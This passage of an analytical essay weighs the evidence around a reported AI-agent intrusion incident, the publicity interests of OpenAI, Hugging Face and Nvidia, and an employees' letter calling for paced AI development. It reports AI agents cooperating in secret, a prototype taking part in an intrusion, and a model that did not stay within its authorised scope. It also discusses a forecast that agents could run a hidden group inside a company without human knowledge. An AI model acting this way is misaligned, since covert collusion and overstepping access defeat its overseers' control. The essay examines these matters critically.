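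Patel had relied on his sense of what sounds absurd, and he was wrong. Tetlock found that detailed scenarios lead experts to overestimate probabilities, but here a detailed scenario made a listener less willing to believe it. According to Platformer, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that readers would have dismissed the investigators' findings as "too on the nose" had they appeared as fiction. Companies' staff also see new models long before anyone else. Patel told Cotra that the best model then available to the public had been in use inside Anthropic since February, so outsiders' knowledge of what was possible was about six months out of date.

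The real events confirmed that agents would cooperate in secret, but not the takeover that Greenblatt and Patel had been debating. Patel still thinks superintelligence may be five to ten years away. Cotra thinks that unless security improves dramatically, agents will quite likely be able to set up a hidden group of agents inside an AI company within six months, by early 2027, and run it without any human's knowledge. If no such group is discovered by then, the reason may be better security, or companies may have failed to notice one that was well hidden.

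Private information can give insiders reason to be calm as well as alarmed. It gave OpenAI's staff reason to be calm in June, when they let the test continue. Outsiders could not question that judgement because they had no way to know the staff had made it.

### Publicity and costly acts

Newport accuses OpenAI of presenting such incidents as the inevitable result of increasingly powerful AI, and itself as the technology's reluctant steward. He thinks companies test agents' hacking ability because high scores are good marketing. His suspicion about how OpenAI describes the incidents is fair, and would be hard for any investigation to disprove.

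What OpenAI gave up is evidence against the claim that it invented the incident. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that it had paused training after the intrusion, and the company said one such pause lasted two weeks. It also permanently deactivated an internal prototype that had taken part in the intrusion. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Alexander argued that a company wouldn't invent an incident that made it stop training, but said he would change his mind if OpenAI turned out to have needed to stop for other reasons.

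An act that requires sacrifice is better evidence than a dramatic statement, but like Berg's moratorium, it mainly shows sincerity, and sometimes it doesn't show even that. After a break-in that drew in law enforcement, a pause may be less harmful to a company than carrying on and having a second break-in. A two-week halt is also consistent with OpenAI needing to repair a leaky test environment. The shelved release is more informative because the reported reason was the model's behavior.

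Altman said that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander was unimpressed, because Altman had read the literature on AI risk and ought to have expected something like it. He would have trusted Altman more if he had been unsurprised, as Eliezer Yudkowsky usually is. Both reactions can be useful evidence. Yudkowsky's lack of surprise supports his forecasts, but a change of tone from someone who reacted calmly to earlier incidents is more informative about this one.

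Hugging Face had its own interests. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for more transparency and 100 million dollars to help the Hugging Face community build defences with AI. The company also benefits when people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the guardrails blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Alexander accepts this account but objects to Delangue sharing posts about the model's "heroic stand". The model helped staff work out what had happened, but it didn't stop the attack or identify the culprit.

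Other companies soon used the episode to their advantage. On 27 July the chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open tools for security, which Newton regarded mostly as a lobbying effort. The lesson that open models keep people safe suited the victim and many of its partners, which is a reason to be careful with that lesson, though not to doubt the break-in. Newton discloses at the top of his column that he has a stake too, because his fiancé works at Anthropic.

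### The employees' letter

Soon after the intrusion became public, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and five of Anthropic's seven founders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed after publication. OpenAI's corporate account appeared to endorse the letter, although Altman hadn't signed when Alexander wrote about it.

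The employees who signed the letter know what unreleased models can do, and many would probably earn less if development slowed, so their warning deserves more attention than the same warning from an outside campaigner. But a thousand signatures should not be treated as independent judgements, because employees risk very little by signing something their own executives support. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had taken part in the "language". Alexander saw a 30% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter and had let safety groups present it publicly. Nobody has published how many employees declined to sign.

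The signatories also didn't promise to stop anything, and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter was too little, too late. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, explained the modest wording as a response to a coordination problem. Each company believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing because its competitors would carry on, and the United States fears that China would do the same if it stopped. In his view, people signed to let everyone know that they would accept a slowdown if others did too. If he is right, the letter was, at least inside the companies, something like the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never come. When Altman was asked in Washington whether he would discuss a deceleration with the Trump administration, he said that he wouldn't use that word.
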